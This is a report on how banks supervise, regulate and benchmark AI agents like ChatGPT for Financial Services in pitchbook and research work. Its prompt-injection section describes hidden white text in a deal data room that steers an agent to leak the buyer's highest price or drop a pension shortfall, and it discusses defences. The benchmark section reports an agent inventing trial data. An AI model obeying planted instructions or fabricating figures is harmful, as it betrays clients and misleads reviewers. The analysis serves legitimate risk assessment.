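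A bank may want ChatGPT to delete chats quickly so that there is less to steal, but this can leave gaps in the bank's archive. Suppose ChatGPT deletes chats and their logs after 30 days, and the export to the archive fails for 45 days before anyone notices. The records from the first 15 days of the failure would be lost. Comparing the number of exported conversations with the number of active users each day would reveal the failure much sooner.

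A complete chat log may not be enough to reconstruct a piece of work. If a banker relied on a highlighted table in OpenAI's hosted data, and OpenAI later updates its copy, the old link may no longer lead to what she saw. The bank should save a copy of the evidence with the finished document and record which AI model produced the work, since OpenAI adds newer models as they come out. GRC Report's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk* lists logging outputs and tracking models among the practices that FINRA encourages.

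### Supervising people who use agents

FINRA Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a system for supervising its staff, with written procedures and named supervisors. It covers the review of correspondence and internal communications about investment banking and securities business. Firms can concentrate on the riskiest messages, but they need evidence of each review, and FINRA does not count merely opening a message as a review.

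A supervisor's main difficulty is the number of answers. Ten analysts who each get 40 answers a day from ChatGPT give their supervisor 400 to check. If she reads a random 5%, or 20 answers, she has a one-in-twenty chance of seeing any given answer that contains another client's secret. Searching the logs for the names of companies the team should know nothing about would probably catch more. OpenAI's export makes that search possible, but the bank has to write it, run it and follow up on the results.

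FINRA first discussed AI agents in the annual oversight report it released in December 2025, and its existing rules still apply to them. The law firm DLA Piper says in *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) that, in practice, firms should adapt their written procedures to the technology they use where necessary. For example, a procedure that requires an associate to "check the analyst's work" may need to specify that she opens the citations and tests the formulas.

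FINRA's newest report came out on 7 December 2026. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reported that FINRA regards agents as an emerging risk because they can go beyond their intended task and because one invented fact can lead to more errors in later steps. FINRA's suggested practices include limiting agents' access, keeping detailed logs of their activity, making clear who has the authority to shut an agent down, and giving agents no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts.

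OpenAI's controls match several of these suggestions. Roles and connector switches limit what an agent can access, and exported logs record at least part of its activity. Administrators can also turn off a connector, but someone needs the authority to do so overnight, even when a deal team is waiting for its slides. Preparing a pitchbook does not require a link to trading or payments, so a bank can easily leave those links out, as suggested.

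### Independent research

FINRA Rule 2241 protects research analysts from pressure by colleagues who want business from the companies the analysts cover. Investment bankers may not supervise analysts or approve their research before publication, and analysts may not help pitch for investment banking business. Separate ChatGPT workspaces for analysts and bankers can keep bankers from seeing draft research.

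Bankers can also influence research more subtly, through shared instructions. Suppose the banking department writes a skill for calculating adjusted EBITDA that treats almost every restructuring cost as unusual, and the research department adopts it. The bankers' preference would then raise the adjusted profits in every research note, even though no banker had read a draft. OpenAI lets a firm control access to skills by role. The research department should write its own skills or have someone independent of banking approve the ones it borrows.

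Under the SEC's Regulation AC, an analyst must certify that a research report accurately reflects her personal views, and disclose whether any of her pay relates to them. She can sign a note that ChatGPT drafted if she holds the views in it, but no software control can establish that she does. The logs may even be evidence against her if they show that she published a recommendation 40 seconds after ChatGPT proposed it, without opening a source.

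### What bank regulators expect

Large groups also own banks that take deposits, which have their own supervisors. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other federal agencies replaced guidance from 2011 on the risks of quantitative models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. The guidance isn't enforceable. The agencies said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI.

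The exclusion covers GPT-6 Astra but perhaps not everything that bankers make with it. The guidance applies to complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates, and not to simple arithmetic in spreadsheets. It clearly doesn't cover multiplying Birch's adjusted EBITDA by ten, but it might cover an elaborate valuation, whether ChatGPT or an analyst built it. Lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell note that generative AI, though excluded from the guidance, remains subject to the general expectations for managing risk.

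On 4 November, the OCC announced a more specific framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework* (2026). The title uses the US administration's current name for AI. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls should depend on the harm an agent could do rather than on how advanced it is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, using ChatGPT to draft a pitchbook that three people will review is fairly low-risk, and the risk rises when an administrator lets it change files in other systems.

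The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), stresses that the OCC's framework creates no new requirements for banks. The framework is still a good guide to what examiners may ask. Examiners had begun to raise AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

The agencies' joint guidance on outside suppliers dates from 2023, and the OCC's website still linked to it in November. A bank remains responsible for work it hands to another company. The guidance describes checks before signing a contract, monitoring afterwards and a plan for ending the contract. For this product, the checks should cover both OpenAI and the data companies behind the connectors.

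In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority set out its expectations for agentic AI on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses technology providers as well as financial firms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) summarises the main message, which is that legal obligations stay with the firm and its senior managers. Britain and the EU prohibit insider dealing and the unlawful disclosure of inside information. Advisers on a deal must keep a list of the people with access to that information, and a carelessly shared workspace could make the list much longer. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act adds detailed requirements for contracts with technology suppliers. The EU's AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but not drafting pitchbooks or company research.

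### When a document misdirects an agent

An AI model receives both its user's request and the documents it retrieves as text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. Prompt injection is a deliberate attempt to exploit this weakness. The documents in a deal often come from people whose interests differ from those of the bank's client.

Suppose Elm's analyst asks ChatGPT to summarise 300 contracts that Birch has put in an online document room. One contains a hidden instruction, in white type on a white background, for any AI agent to find the buyer's highest price and include it in a question to the seller. Bidders often send questions through the same system. If the agent can read Elm's valuation and post questions, it could follow the instruction and reveal to the seller the most the fund would pay.

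In *FINRA's 2026 report addresses emerging trends and current practices*, Deschamps Marquis lists two FINRA concerns that fit this case: agents that act beyond the user's intention, and the accidental disclosure of sensitive information. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework treats the breadth of an agent's permissions as something an attacker can exploit.

AI companies reply that they train models to follow the user's instructions over those in a document, and that filters can remove hidden text before the model reads it. Both measures help, but an attacker can keep rewording the instruction until one version works. A bank gets stronger protection by switching off the agent's ability to post questions, because the agent then can't send the price even if it follows the attacker's instruction. Requiring a person to read and approve each outgoing message also works.

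An attacker could instead hide an instruction to leave a pension shortfall out of the agent's summary. This would work even if the agent had no write permission, and every citation in the summary could still be correct. The best defence is for someone to read the most important contracts in full. Public filings carry less risk, because a listed company that planted such text would be deceiving its own investors in a document that anyone can inspect. OpenAI's launch announcement does not discuss misdirection, so a bank should ask OpenAI what tests it has run with hostile documents.

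### Reliance on a few suppliers

Regulators also worry about many banks depending on the same companies. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that banking regulators were increasing their efforts to contain AI risks. According to GRC Report, FINRA had already warned that a failure at a critical supplier can create risks for the whole financial system.

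In the simplest case, an outage on the night before Alder's meeting would leave analysts at every bank that uses ChatGPT without the tool at once. They could still finish their Excel and PowerPoint files by hand, and a late pitchbook does not threaten the financial system as a failure of payments would. Banks can also keep a contract with a second AI company, but that becomes less useful as a bank builds more of its templates, skills and data links around one product and its junior staff get out of practice at doing the work themselves.

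Shared mistakes are harder to guard against. Suppose analysts at ten banks each copy a company's profit from its filing, and each has a 2% chance of getting it wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least five are wrong is less than one in a million. If all ten instead take the figure from one database with the same error rate, there is a 2% chance that all ten are wrong. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but in the second, an investor comparing the ten research notes would find that they agree even if the figure is wrong.

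Many analysts already subscribe to the same few data services, and a supplier can correct a shared error for everyone at once, but only after somebody notices it. A second AI model would not help to catch the error if both models use the same database. For an independent check of the figures that matter most to a valuation, an analyst has to go back to the company's own filing.

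## Tests of finding and calculating financial figures

Researchers can test how well an AI agent finds figures in filings by asking questions with one right answer, such as "what were Birch's sales last year?", and having a computer mark the responses. Some benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems), such as BankerToolBench, instead grade complete pieces of banking work, which takes more judgement. Tests with a single right answer are cheaper to run and their results are harder to dispute, although people can still disagree about what the right answer is.

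### OfficeQA Pro

In March 2026 Databricks, a data software company, published *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi, Collins and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 133 questions about the US Treasury Bulletins, which contain nearly a century of government tables on taxes, spending and debt. The archive has 89,000 pages and more than 26 million numbers. An agent gets the archive and a question, and must return the answer.

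To answer one question, the agent has to calculate the difference between US spending on national defence in 1940 and in 1953, adjusted for inflation. It has to find 24 monthly figures in two bulletins, add up each year, look up a consumer price index on the web, adjust the totals, subtract one from the other and round to two decimal places. Each step is manageable for a numerate graduate, but a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong. About six in ten of the questions need more than basic arithmetic, such as fitting a trend line.

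The Treasury often revised its figures months or years after first publishing them. Unless a question specifies otherwise, the agent must use the latest revision, so copying a number correctly from the first table it finds can still give a wrong answer. The tables also have several layers of headings, long footnotes, and units that change from thousands to millions of dollars. Bulletins from before 1996 are scans of paper, and software can misread a digit or put it in the wrong column. Even when GPT-5.4 had the right pages, it did about 15% worse on documents from the 1930s to the 1970s than on later ones.

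The marking is strict, so 543.1 million is wrong if the answer is 543 million. Databricks tested three agents, each running on its maker's own software. It also measured how much they improved when given either a version of the archive that Databricks' software had already converted into text or the right pages.

| AI model | Whole archive, original files | Whole archive, converted text | Right pages, original files | Right pages, converted text |
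|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 48.1%, $4.55 | 54.1%, $5.93 | 60.9%, $1.19 | 66.9%, $2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 36.1%, $1.79 | 56.4%, $1.26 | 54.9%, $0.44 | 65.4%, $0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 18.1%, $6.21 | 29.3%, $1.61 | 39.1%, $0.76 | 46.6%, $0.23 |

The dollar figures are average costs per question. With the original files, the agents averaged 34.1%. With the archive converted to text, GPT-5.4 answered 27 more questions correctly and cost about 30% less. Databricks sells the conversion software, so it has an interest in this result, but the gain is large. The result somewhat supports OpenAI's argument for indexing and hosting financial data itself, since agents are less likely to misread clean, searchable tables.

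Even with the right pages already converted into text, the best agent got a third of the questions wrong. Most of these errors came from rounding too early or using the wrong formula, and some came from reading the wrong row or column. Checking that a citation is correct would not catch most of them.

These percentages come from questions that Databricks selected for difficulty, so they don't measure how often agents err on ordinary questions. The company started with 246 questions that AI models could not answer from memory, and moved 113 into an easier set because two leading agents had both answered them correctly. An agent that got 70% of the hard questions right and all of the easy ones would score 84% on the full 246.

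People also found the questions hard. Three annotators who had helped write the benchmark answered 30 questions from the full set that they had not seen before. Searching the archive themselves, they got 35% right and took an average of 31 minutes per question, while the three agents averaged 50% and 15 minutes. The sample is small, and the agents are being compared with one person's first attempt. The annotators worked alone and knew the researchers were timing them, whereas an associate and a vice-president review an analyst's figures before a client sees them.

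### Later scores and disputed answers

Scores rose quickly after March. In May, OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) reported a score of 50% for GPT-5.5, the best result at the time. OpenAI also claimed that GPT-5.5 made 46% fewer errors than GPT-5.4. A rise from Databricks' 36.1% to 50% would cut errors by only 22%, so OpenAI presumably compared results from a different set-up.

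Parsewise, which sells document-analysis software, then took the lead by one question. Bozhinov, in *Our data engine outperforms frontier models in grounded reasoning*, reported that the company's system scored 58.65%, against 57.90% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Those percentages are 78 and 77 correct answers out of 133.

Bozhinov also said that the system had found better answers than the official ones to 15 questions. According to Parsewise, later revisions in the bulletins supersede the official answers. Counting those 15 as correct would raise the system's score to 69.92%, or 93 questions. Parsewise would benefit from this correction, so Databricks or someone else without a stake should check it. If Parsewise is right about all 15, an agent that always used the latest revision could score no more than 89% on the official answers.

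The OfficeQA Pro scores attributed to OpenAI for the September launch are 69.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 60.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are unconfirmed, and the long tables of results in OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, do not include the benchmark. Both percentages match whole numbers of questions (93 and 80 out of 133), as real scores should. But 93 is also Parsewise's revised total, so anyone quoting the Astra figure should first check that it isn't Parsewise's score.

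### How much 133 questions can settle

If the attributed scores are right, Astra answered 13 more questions correctly than Sol. A buyer would want to know whether Astra would also do better on similar new questions.

If p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions, the standard error of a score is √(p(1−p)/n). For Astra that is √(0.699 × 0.301 / 133), or about 4 percentage points. A 95% range extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the score, which gives 62% to 78% for Astra and 52% to 68% for Sol. If the models had answered separate sets of 133 questions, the 10-point gap between them would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance.

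However, both models would have answered the same questions, which allows a more precise comparison. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong help to show which is better, and the two totals are not enough to work out how many of these there were. Both rows in this invented table fit the same scores.

| | Both right | Only Astra right | Only Sol right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
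| Models rarely differ | 75 | 18 | 5 | 35 |
| Models often differ | 60 | 33 | 20 | 20 |

If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 5 would happen by chance about 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 33 to 20 about 10% of the time. The first split would be good evidence that Astra is better, and the second would be fairly weak evidence, so OpenAI would need to publish the results for each question to settle the matter.

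The 15 disputed answers also complicate the comparison, because the models are only 13 questions apart. Changing those answers could widen the gap, narrow it or leave it unchanged, depending on which model used the revised figures.

### A second test on unfamiliar documents

Databricks put the questions and answers for OfficeQA Pro on a public website, so later models may have been trained on them. Developers can also tune their software to the Treasury Bulletins without improving it at other tasks. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes a follow-up from mid-2026 that tests whether progress on the original test carries over to new material. Its 90 questions are about another Treasury archive, which contains about 120,000 pages of accounts of the government's receipts and spending from 1793 to 2024.

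One of the easier questions is what John Jay earned as chief justice in the second half of 1793. The clerk wrote "do.", short for "ditto", instead of repeating the description of each payment, and an agent that misreads this may miss the payments. A harder question is to find the average yearly rise in spending on Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, between 1990 and 1994. The agent has to open five annual reports and take each year's figure from the column of revised numbers for the previous year.

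GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software, answered 30 of the 90 new questions correctly (33.3%), at $4.70 per attempt. Its reported score on the earlier test was 60.2%. Familiarity with the old archive may explain part of the drop, but the new questions are also harder, drawing on an average of 6.7 documents each instead of about two.

Databricks found that the software around the model mattered as much as the choice of model. Five models averaged 26% in their makers' own software and 50% in Genie, an agent that Databricks sells. Fable 5 cost $37.36 per attempt in Anthropic's software, partly because it repeatedly tried to convert documents. In Genie, its score rose by 14 points and its cost fell by about 90%. A university team won a competition on the same questions with 63.3%, the highest score Databricks reported. GPT-6 Astra's score in other software could therefore be well above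 or below its accuracy for a banker using ChatGPT for Financial Services.

### Model ML's comparison by task and price

In September, Model ML, which sells AI software to financial firms, tested GPT-6 Astra on the Model ML Composite, a benchmark whose tasks are closer to its clients' work than questions about Treasury accounts are. Its software uses the benchmark to send each task to the model that suits it best, whichever company made it. The table shows the scores and costs per task that Model ML gave for each model.

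| Category | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical finance | 93.21, $6.92 | 92.54, $5.23 | 92.39, $0.97 | – |
| Financial workflows | 72.36, $1.61 | 60.00, $1.82 | 76.33, $0.45 | – |
| Finding facts in one document | 86.30, $0.68 | – | 81.48, about $0.23 | 82.96 |
| Finding facts across several documents | 78.71, $2.11 | – | 63.23, $0.45 | 76.77, $0.97 |
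| Making PowerPoint slides | 80.88, $4.65 | 80.79, $12.71 | – | 72.25, $2.01 |

Astra came first in four of the five categories. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash beat it by about four points on financial workflows and cost 72% less. In analytical finance, Astra beat Gemini by less than one point but cost seven times as much.

Model ML did not publish the tasks, how many there were, how it graded them or any margins of error, so nobody can tell whether the smallest gaps between scores are due to chance. If each analytical task were marked right or wrong, and each model had a different set, reliably distinguishing 93.21 from 92.39 would take more than 7,000 tasks per model. Model ML calls the top three models in the analytical category "effectively on par".

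It also states that Astra was cheaper than the next-best model in three of the four categories it won, but by its own figures the runner-up was cheaper in two of them, analytical finance and finding facts across several documents. The company makes its money by switching between models, so it has a commercial reason to find that no single model is best at everything. The finding may still be right, but a bank choosing between one supplier and several should also look for independent confirmation.

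The costs still help show when a better model is worth the money. Model ML does not specify whether its scores are percentages of correct answers. If they are, then over 1,000 questions that each draw on several documents, Astra would make about 155 fewer mistakes than Gemini and cost $1,660 more, or roughly $11 for each mistake avoided. Compared with Sol, it would make only 19 fewer mistakes and cost $1,140 more, or about $59 for each one avoided. At the $150 an hour that OpenAI paid former bankers in Project Mercury, $59 pays for about 24 minutes of work. Choosing Astra over Sol would then make sense if an average mistake takes longer than that to find and fix, or if a mistake might reach a client. These are September prices, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra costs less per token.

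In Model ML's breakdown of the slide results, Astra scored 69.14 for following instructions, against 61.93 for Sol, and 86.30 for a category called "banker writing / paired slides", against 80.00. Astra scored 76.83 for visual quality. Model ML gives a range for Sol's visual quality, and the top of that range, 72.25, is also Sol's overall slide score, so the overall scores may not measure the same thing for both models. Astra's median time was 290 seconds, against 441 for Sol, and each model finished 95% of its presentations. None of the published measures covers whether the numbers on a slide match their source, so an attractive slide with outdated figures could have scored well.

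### What OpenAI's hallucination figures measure

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported a rate of 4.2% for the model on an internal "hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A hallucination is usually a false statement that a model presents as fact, so a banker might read these figures as the share of answers that contain an invented number.

These figures probably measure something narrower. OpenAI lists them with its results on alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend), not with its results on professional work. The accompanying text says that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misstate its capabilities and what it has access to. The drop from 12.2% to 4.2% is about threefold, so the figures and this claim very likely refer to the same test, although OpenAI does not explicitly link them.

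A lower rate of such claims would still help a bank. If an analyst asks for Birch's debt from Capital IQ while the link is down, a false report that the model checked Capital IQ is more dangerous than a report that the link failed. But a model that reports its tool use accurately can still take a figure from the wrong year.

OpenAI's results on a test called MRCR measure more directly how well a model finds information. The model has to pick out the right one of several very similar items in a long text. On texts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, Astra scored 96.3% and Sol 73.8%. This ability should help with a large set of contracts, but the test doesn't require the model to decide which of two conflicting figures is current or to calculate anything from them.

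OpenAI reports each model's highest score across effort levels, so a model set to low effort may do worse than its reported score. OpenAI ran the tests in its research environment or through its API, and warns that results in ChatGPT may differ slightly.

### From a benchmark score to a banker's answer

None of these tests ran inside ChatGPT for Financial Services with its built-in data, and the product may now use a newer model than GPT-6 Astra. The tests are therefore better evidence of which mistakes to look for than of how often the product makes them.

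The product could do better on routine questions than the benchmark results suggest, because Daloopa has already extracted figures from companies' filings. Finding Birch's sales doesn't require reading a decades-old scan. Several of the benchmarks' difficulties still apply, since companies restate past results, change how they divide their business into segments and move important details into footnotes, as the Treasury did. An associate checking the product's work should look first at restated figures, units and any number the model calculated itself.

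Even a low error rate matters in a document with many figures. If a pitchbook has 40 numbers and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 45%. At 99.5% each, it rises to 82%. Real mistakes tend to cluster, because one wrong input affects every figure that depends on it. At the same error rate, clustering makes a document somewhat more likely to have no errors, but those with errors tend to have more of them.

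If the product gets about 5% of simple look-ups wrong, a bank testing it on its own past deals needs roughly 460 questions to measure that error rate to within two percentage points. The bank should include plenty of restated figures and keep the result for every question. When OpenAI changes the model, the bank can then run the same questions again and see which answers got better or worse.

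## Tests of complete spreadsheets, presentations and reports

A pitchbook can have the right valuation on every page and still be unusable because its spreadsheet doesn't recalculate or its slides contradict each other. OfficeQA Pro, which grades one number at a time, would not catch either fault. In other tests, AI agents produce complete pieces of banking work, which are scored against a rubric, a list of criteria that often carry different weights. None of the tests in this section used ChatGPT for Financial Services.

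### How BankerToolBench works

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), published in April, is the most detailed of these tests. Most of the researchers work at Handshake AI, which supplies experts to help AI companies train and evaluate their models, and so benefits if models seem to need more expert help.

A total of 502 current and former bankers contributed to the test. Of these, 172 spent more than 5,700 hours writing and checking the tasks. Another 193 described how often junior bankers do each kind of work, how long it takes and how much harm a mistake can do. Another 129 answered questions about the AI tools they would pay for, and eight gave hour-long interviews. The surveys determined the mix of 100 tasks, which includes 18 discounted cash flow analyses, 15 leveraged buyout or credit models and 10 comparisons of listed companies. The average task took bankers five hours,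 and the longest took 21. In 36 of the tasks, the agent has to deliver Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files together.

Each task closely follows a request its author received at work, with some extra detail on formats and sources that a colleague wouldn't need. The agent gets a folder of files and three tools: a market data service covering about 690 US companies, the SEC's database of filings, and a library of company logos. The agent isn't allowed to use the web, and the data stop at a fixed date in the past, so that later models face the same conditions.

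The author also does the task by hand, compares the result with an AI agent's attempt, and writes the rubric. At least three other bankers then review it. The average rubric has 150 criteria, each marked pass or fail. The rubrics are long because bankers who looked at the same file pointed out very different flaws. The criteria cover the method, formulas, consistency between files, sources, risk warnings and presentation. Each is worth 1 point if it is nice to have, 3 if minor, 5 if major and 10 if critical, and the score is the percentage of available points earned.

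An AI agent grades the work on BankerToolBench. It opens each file, reads the formulas and can run code to check them. To test the agent, two bankers independently marked 1,356 criteria from 13 tasks, and a third settled their disagreements. The agent matched the settled answers on 88.2% of the criteria, and the two bankers matched them on 90.9% and 85.8%. The agent was somewhat lenient, passing 18.6% of the criteria that the bankers had failed, including almost 40% of the failed criteria about following instructions. Its published error rates imply that it passed about 62% of all the criteria and the bankers about 58%, so the benchmark's scores may be a few points too high.

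### One task, from request to score

In one task, a managing director wants to suggest that Raytheon (now RTX) buy General Dynamics, another American defence company. A vice-president asks for a merger model, a spreadsheet that combines the two companies' accounts and shows whether the deal would raise the buyer's earnings per share.

The request sets most of the terms for RTX to buy General Dynamics. RTX pays 20% more than General Dynamics' share price on 19 December 2025, 60% in new shares and 40% in cash, and borrows nearly all of the cash. The merged company saves 10% of its combined selling and administrative costs. The workbook must contain a combined balance sheet and income statement, a five-by-five grid of results, and three drop-down menus, one of which switches between buying General Dynamics' shares and buying its assets. An agent running on GPT-5.4 came close to the banker's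 answer.

| | Banker | GPT-5.4 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Combined net income | $9,567.1m | $9,671.0m |
| Shares after the deal | 1,722.2m | 1,708.0m |
| Earnings per share after the deal | $5.56 | $5.66 |
| RTX's earnings per share alone | $4.85 | $4.92 |
| Increase | 14.5% | 15.2% |

Either version would support the pitch, but the agent's workbook scored only 54 out of 100 on a rubric of 167 criteria. It earned 10 points because its total deal cost of $119.3 billion was within 5% of the banker's $122.6 billion. It lost 10 because RTX's balance sheet didn't balance. The agent had left out $1.8 billion of minority interest, the part of RTX's subsidiaries that belongs to outside investors, so assets came to $162.9 billion and liabilities plus equity to $161.1 billion. It lost another 10 because RTX's net income was typed in instead of calculated by a formula from the lines above. An associate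 could fix both errors fairly quickly, but she would have to find them first, and she would then have good reason to check everything else.

### The position in April

Lau and colleagues tested nine models, running each three times on every task in the same open-source agent software, OpenCode.

| AI model | All 100 tasks | Client materials (27) | Valuation (30) | Financial models and scenarios (37) |
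|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.1 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 53.6 | 51.5 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.2 | 60.3 | 51.2 | 49.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.3 | 57.2 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| GLM 5 | 46.8 | 51.7 | 46.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 42.6 | 46.7 | 43.2 | 38.0 |
| Grok 4 | 31.4 | 39.9 | 29.0 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.4 | 33.9 | 26.2 | 27.7 |

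Even GPT-5.4, the best model tested, failed nearly half the criteria. In March, OpenAI had reported a score of 87.3% for the same model on its own investment banking test, so scores are hard to interpret without knowing the tasks and how they were marked. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on client materials but fell behind on financial models, largely because it typed in key values instead of writing formulas.

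A bank can't tell from a percentage of points whether it could use the work, so 21 bankers also gave 172 ratings to files from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They rated how close each file came to something they would send to their vice-president or managing director. No file got the top rating, "sendable as-is". None was therefore client-ready (fit to send to a client without further work), which is a higher standard because a banker's superiors would still review a "sendable as-is" file.

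When one banker rated a file favourably, a second agreed less than half the time. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* reported that more than half of the bankers would still use the output as a starting point.

Lau and colleagues then chose a score of 80 as the threshold for predicting whether a banker would say a file needs only light edits. GPT-5.4 scored at least 80 on 16% of tasks in a single attempt and on 13% in all three attempts. If it had the same 16% chance of success on every task and every attempt, it would have passed all three on only 0.4% of tasks (0.16³). GPT-5.4 mostly succeeded on the same tasks each time, so a bank could test an agent on its own work to find out which jobs the agent does reliably.

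The newest of these models came out in early 2026, several releases before GPT-6 Astra, and some date from 2025. The agents also lacked the firm templates that the product provides. Adding formatting guidance and banking conventions to the requests raised scores, so a bank that supplies both should get better work from the same model. LLM Stats' *BankerToolBench* lists a newer, unconfirmed score of 76.1% for MiniMax M3, a Chinese model. Future scores will need careful interpretation because the tasks and rubrics are public. When Lau and colleagues trained a small model on 80 of the tasks, its score on the other 20 rose from 1 to 13. They have kept further tasks private to detect models that do well only on the published ones.

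### How the files went wrong

To find out why GPT-5.4's attempts failed, Lau and colleagues had an AI model look for the first clear mistake in each and sort the mistakes into types.

| Where the trouble began | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code and formulas | 41% | The agent deleted a faulty line of code instead of fixing it, leaving a table unformatted |
| Reasoning | 27% | It added $75m of cost savings to revenue |
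| Finding data | 18% | It repeated a failed request for filings and ignored the error message's advice |
| Invented data | 13% | It made up clinical trial results for a drug after finding no filings on it |

The shares measure how often each type of error came first, not how much damage it did. Invented data was the rarest type, but a banker in a hurry could easily miss an invented but plausible trial result for a little-known drug.

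Any of these mistakes can make figures disagree between pages or files, and a client can notice that without knowing any finance. One sales document listed revenue of $189.5 billion for the last twelve months in a box of key figures and revenue of $201.0 billion in a table on the next slide. The table's figure was labelled 2025, so the two may have covered different periods, but the rubric required them to match. GPT-5.4 scored 66% on the checks for internal consistency, which cover whether names, numbers and formulas match. That was the best score of the nine models and higher than its own 57% on technical correctness.

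Such conflicts are likely because agents usually write one program to create the workbook and another to create the slides. If an agent corrects a number in the workbook but doesn't rerun the second program with the new figure, the slide keeps the old one. Analysts who copy figures into PowerPoint by hand have the same problem.

Numbers typed in place of formulas cause a similar fault inside a workbook. For a merger model of Datadog buying PagerDuty, the GPT-5.4 agent did all the calculations in its own code and pasted the results into Excel. It had written a function for adding formulas but never used it. If a banker had changed the purchase price, no other number would have changed. The file scored 22.

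Some lost points reflect a difference of opinion. In a valuation of Uber, the request specified the discount rate and the final multiple but not the growth of revenue and costs, though the accompanying files may have specified it. The banker projected EBITDA of $9.8 billion in 2031, and a Claude Opus 4.6 agent projected $20.0 billion. The agent valued the company at $174.7 billion, about twice the banker's $84.5 billion. The rubric allowed a difference of 5%, so the agent lost 10 points. Its forecast may well have been too optimistic, but a second banker with different assumptions could have failed the same criterion. The workbook also contained no formulas, which any banker would consider a fault.

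### What a high score can hide

Lau and colleagues warn that even files scoring above 95 can fail to be client-ready. For example, a file that misses only one critical item worth 10 points on a 400-point rubric scores 97.5%, but if that item is that the balance sheet must balance, the bank can't send the file. Another file could lose the same 10 points on ten small formatting errors and need only a few minutes' work. GPT-5.4 reached their threshold of 80 for an acceptable file on 16% of tasks but met every critical criterion on only 2%, so about seven in eight of the acceptable files had at least one critical fault.

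A low error rate can mislead in the same way. If a document has 100 figures and each is independently 99% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

In real financial models, though, one mistake leads to others. Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analysts* gives the example of a discount rate for Coupang, an online retailer. The calculation starts with beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the market. A wrong beta makes the cost of equity wrong, which in turn makes the discount rate and any valuation based on it wrong.

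Suppose instead that only 20 of the 100 figures are inputs, each 99% likely to be right, and that correct formulas calculate the other 80. If each input feeds four of those, one wrong input makes five figures wrong. A document still has one wrong figure on average, but the chance that all 100 are right rises to 82% (0.99²⁰).

Review improves the odds in both cases. The table assumes a reviewer who finds and corrects four out of five mistakes.

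| Chance that all 100 figures are right | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| 100 independent figures | 37% | 82% |
| 20 inputs and 80 formulas | 82% | 96% |

In the second case, she has only 20 figures to check against their sources, and each correction carries through to the rest. She loses that advantage if the agent typed in the results.

Four out of five may also be optimistic. In another part of the BankerToolBench study, bankers compared pairs of files without knowing which models had made them. When Lau and colleagues questioned them afterwards, many admitted they had not checked whether key values were formulas. A written checklist would make reviewers less likely to forget that check.

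### Taking every number from a registry

Software can prevent some of these conflicts by storing each figure once and inserting it wherever a document needs it. *Better Deck or Different Judge* (Gibert, Despujols and Rochet, 2026) tested a system built this way on seventeen corporate and investment banking documents in September. The documents included credit reviews, financing pitches and advice on acquisitions, all about real companies and based on public information.

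The system first builds a registry of facts. Each entry has a name, a value, a unit and a period, and a source or formula if there is one. Information that only the bank would hold appears as a named gap. Slide text then refers to each entry by name, and the software fills in the value.

In an invented example from Gibert and colleagues, the registry lists a company's ratio of net debt to EBITDA as 2.99. Any sentence that refers to that entry, on any page, shows exactly 2.99. If the AI model types "about 3.0x" instead, the software rejects the sentence because the digits didn't come from the registry. A second check rejects a slide title that describes the ratio as falling when the registry shows a rise from 2.53 to 2.99.

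The registry can't detect incorrect entries. If someone enters last year's debt, every page will repeat the same wrong ratio, and the consistency may make it look more trustworthy.

Gibert and colleagues compared the system's documents with ones that the same small AI model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote directly from a short prompt. Seven AI judges, including Qwen itself, graded both sets. All seven graded the slides, and five also graded the text alone after the researchers removed signs of the template.

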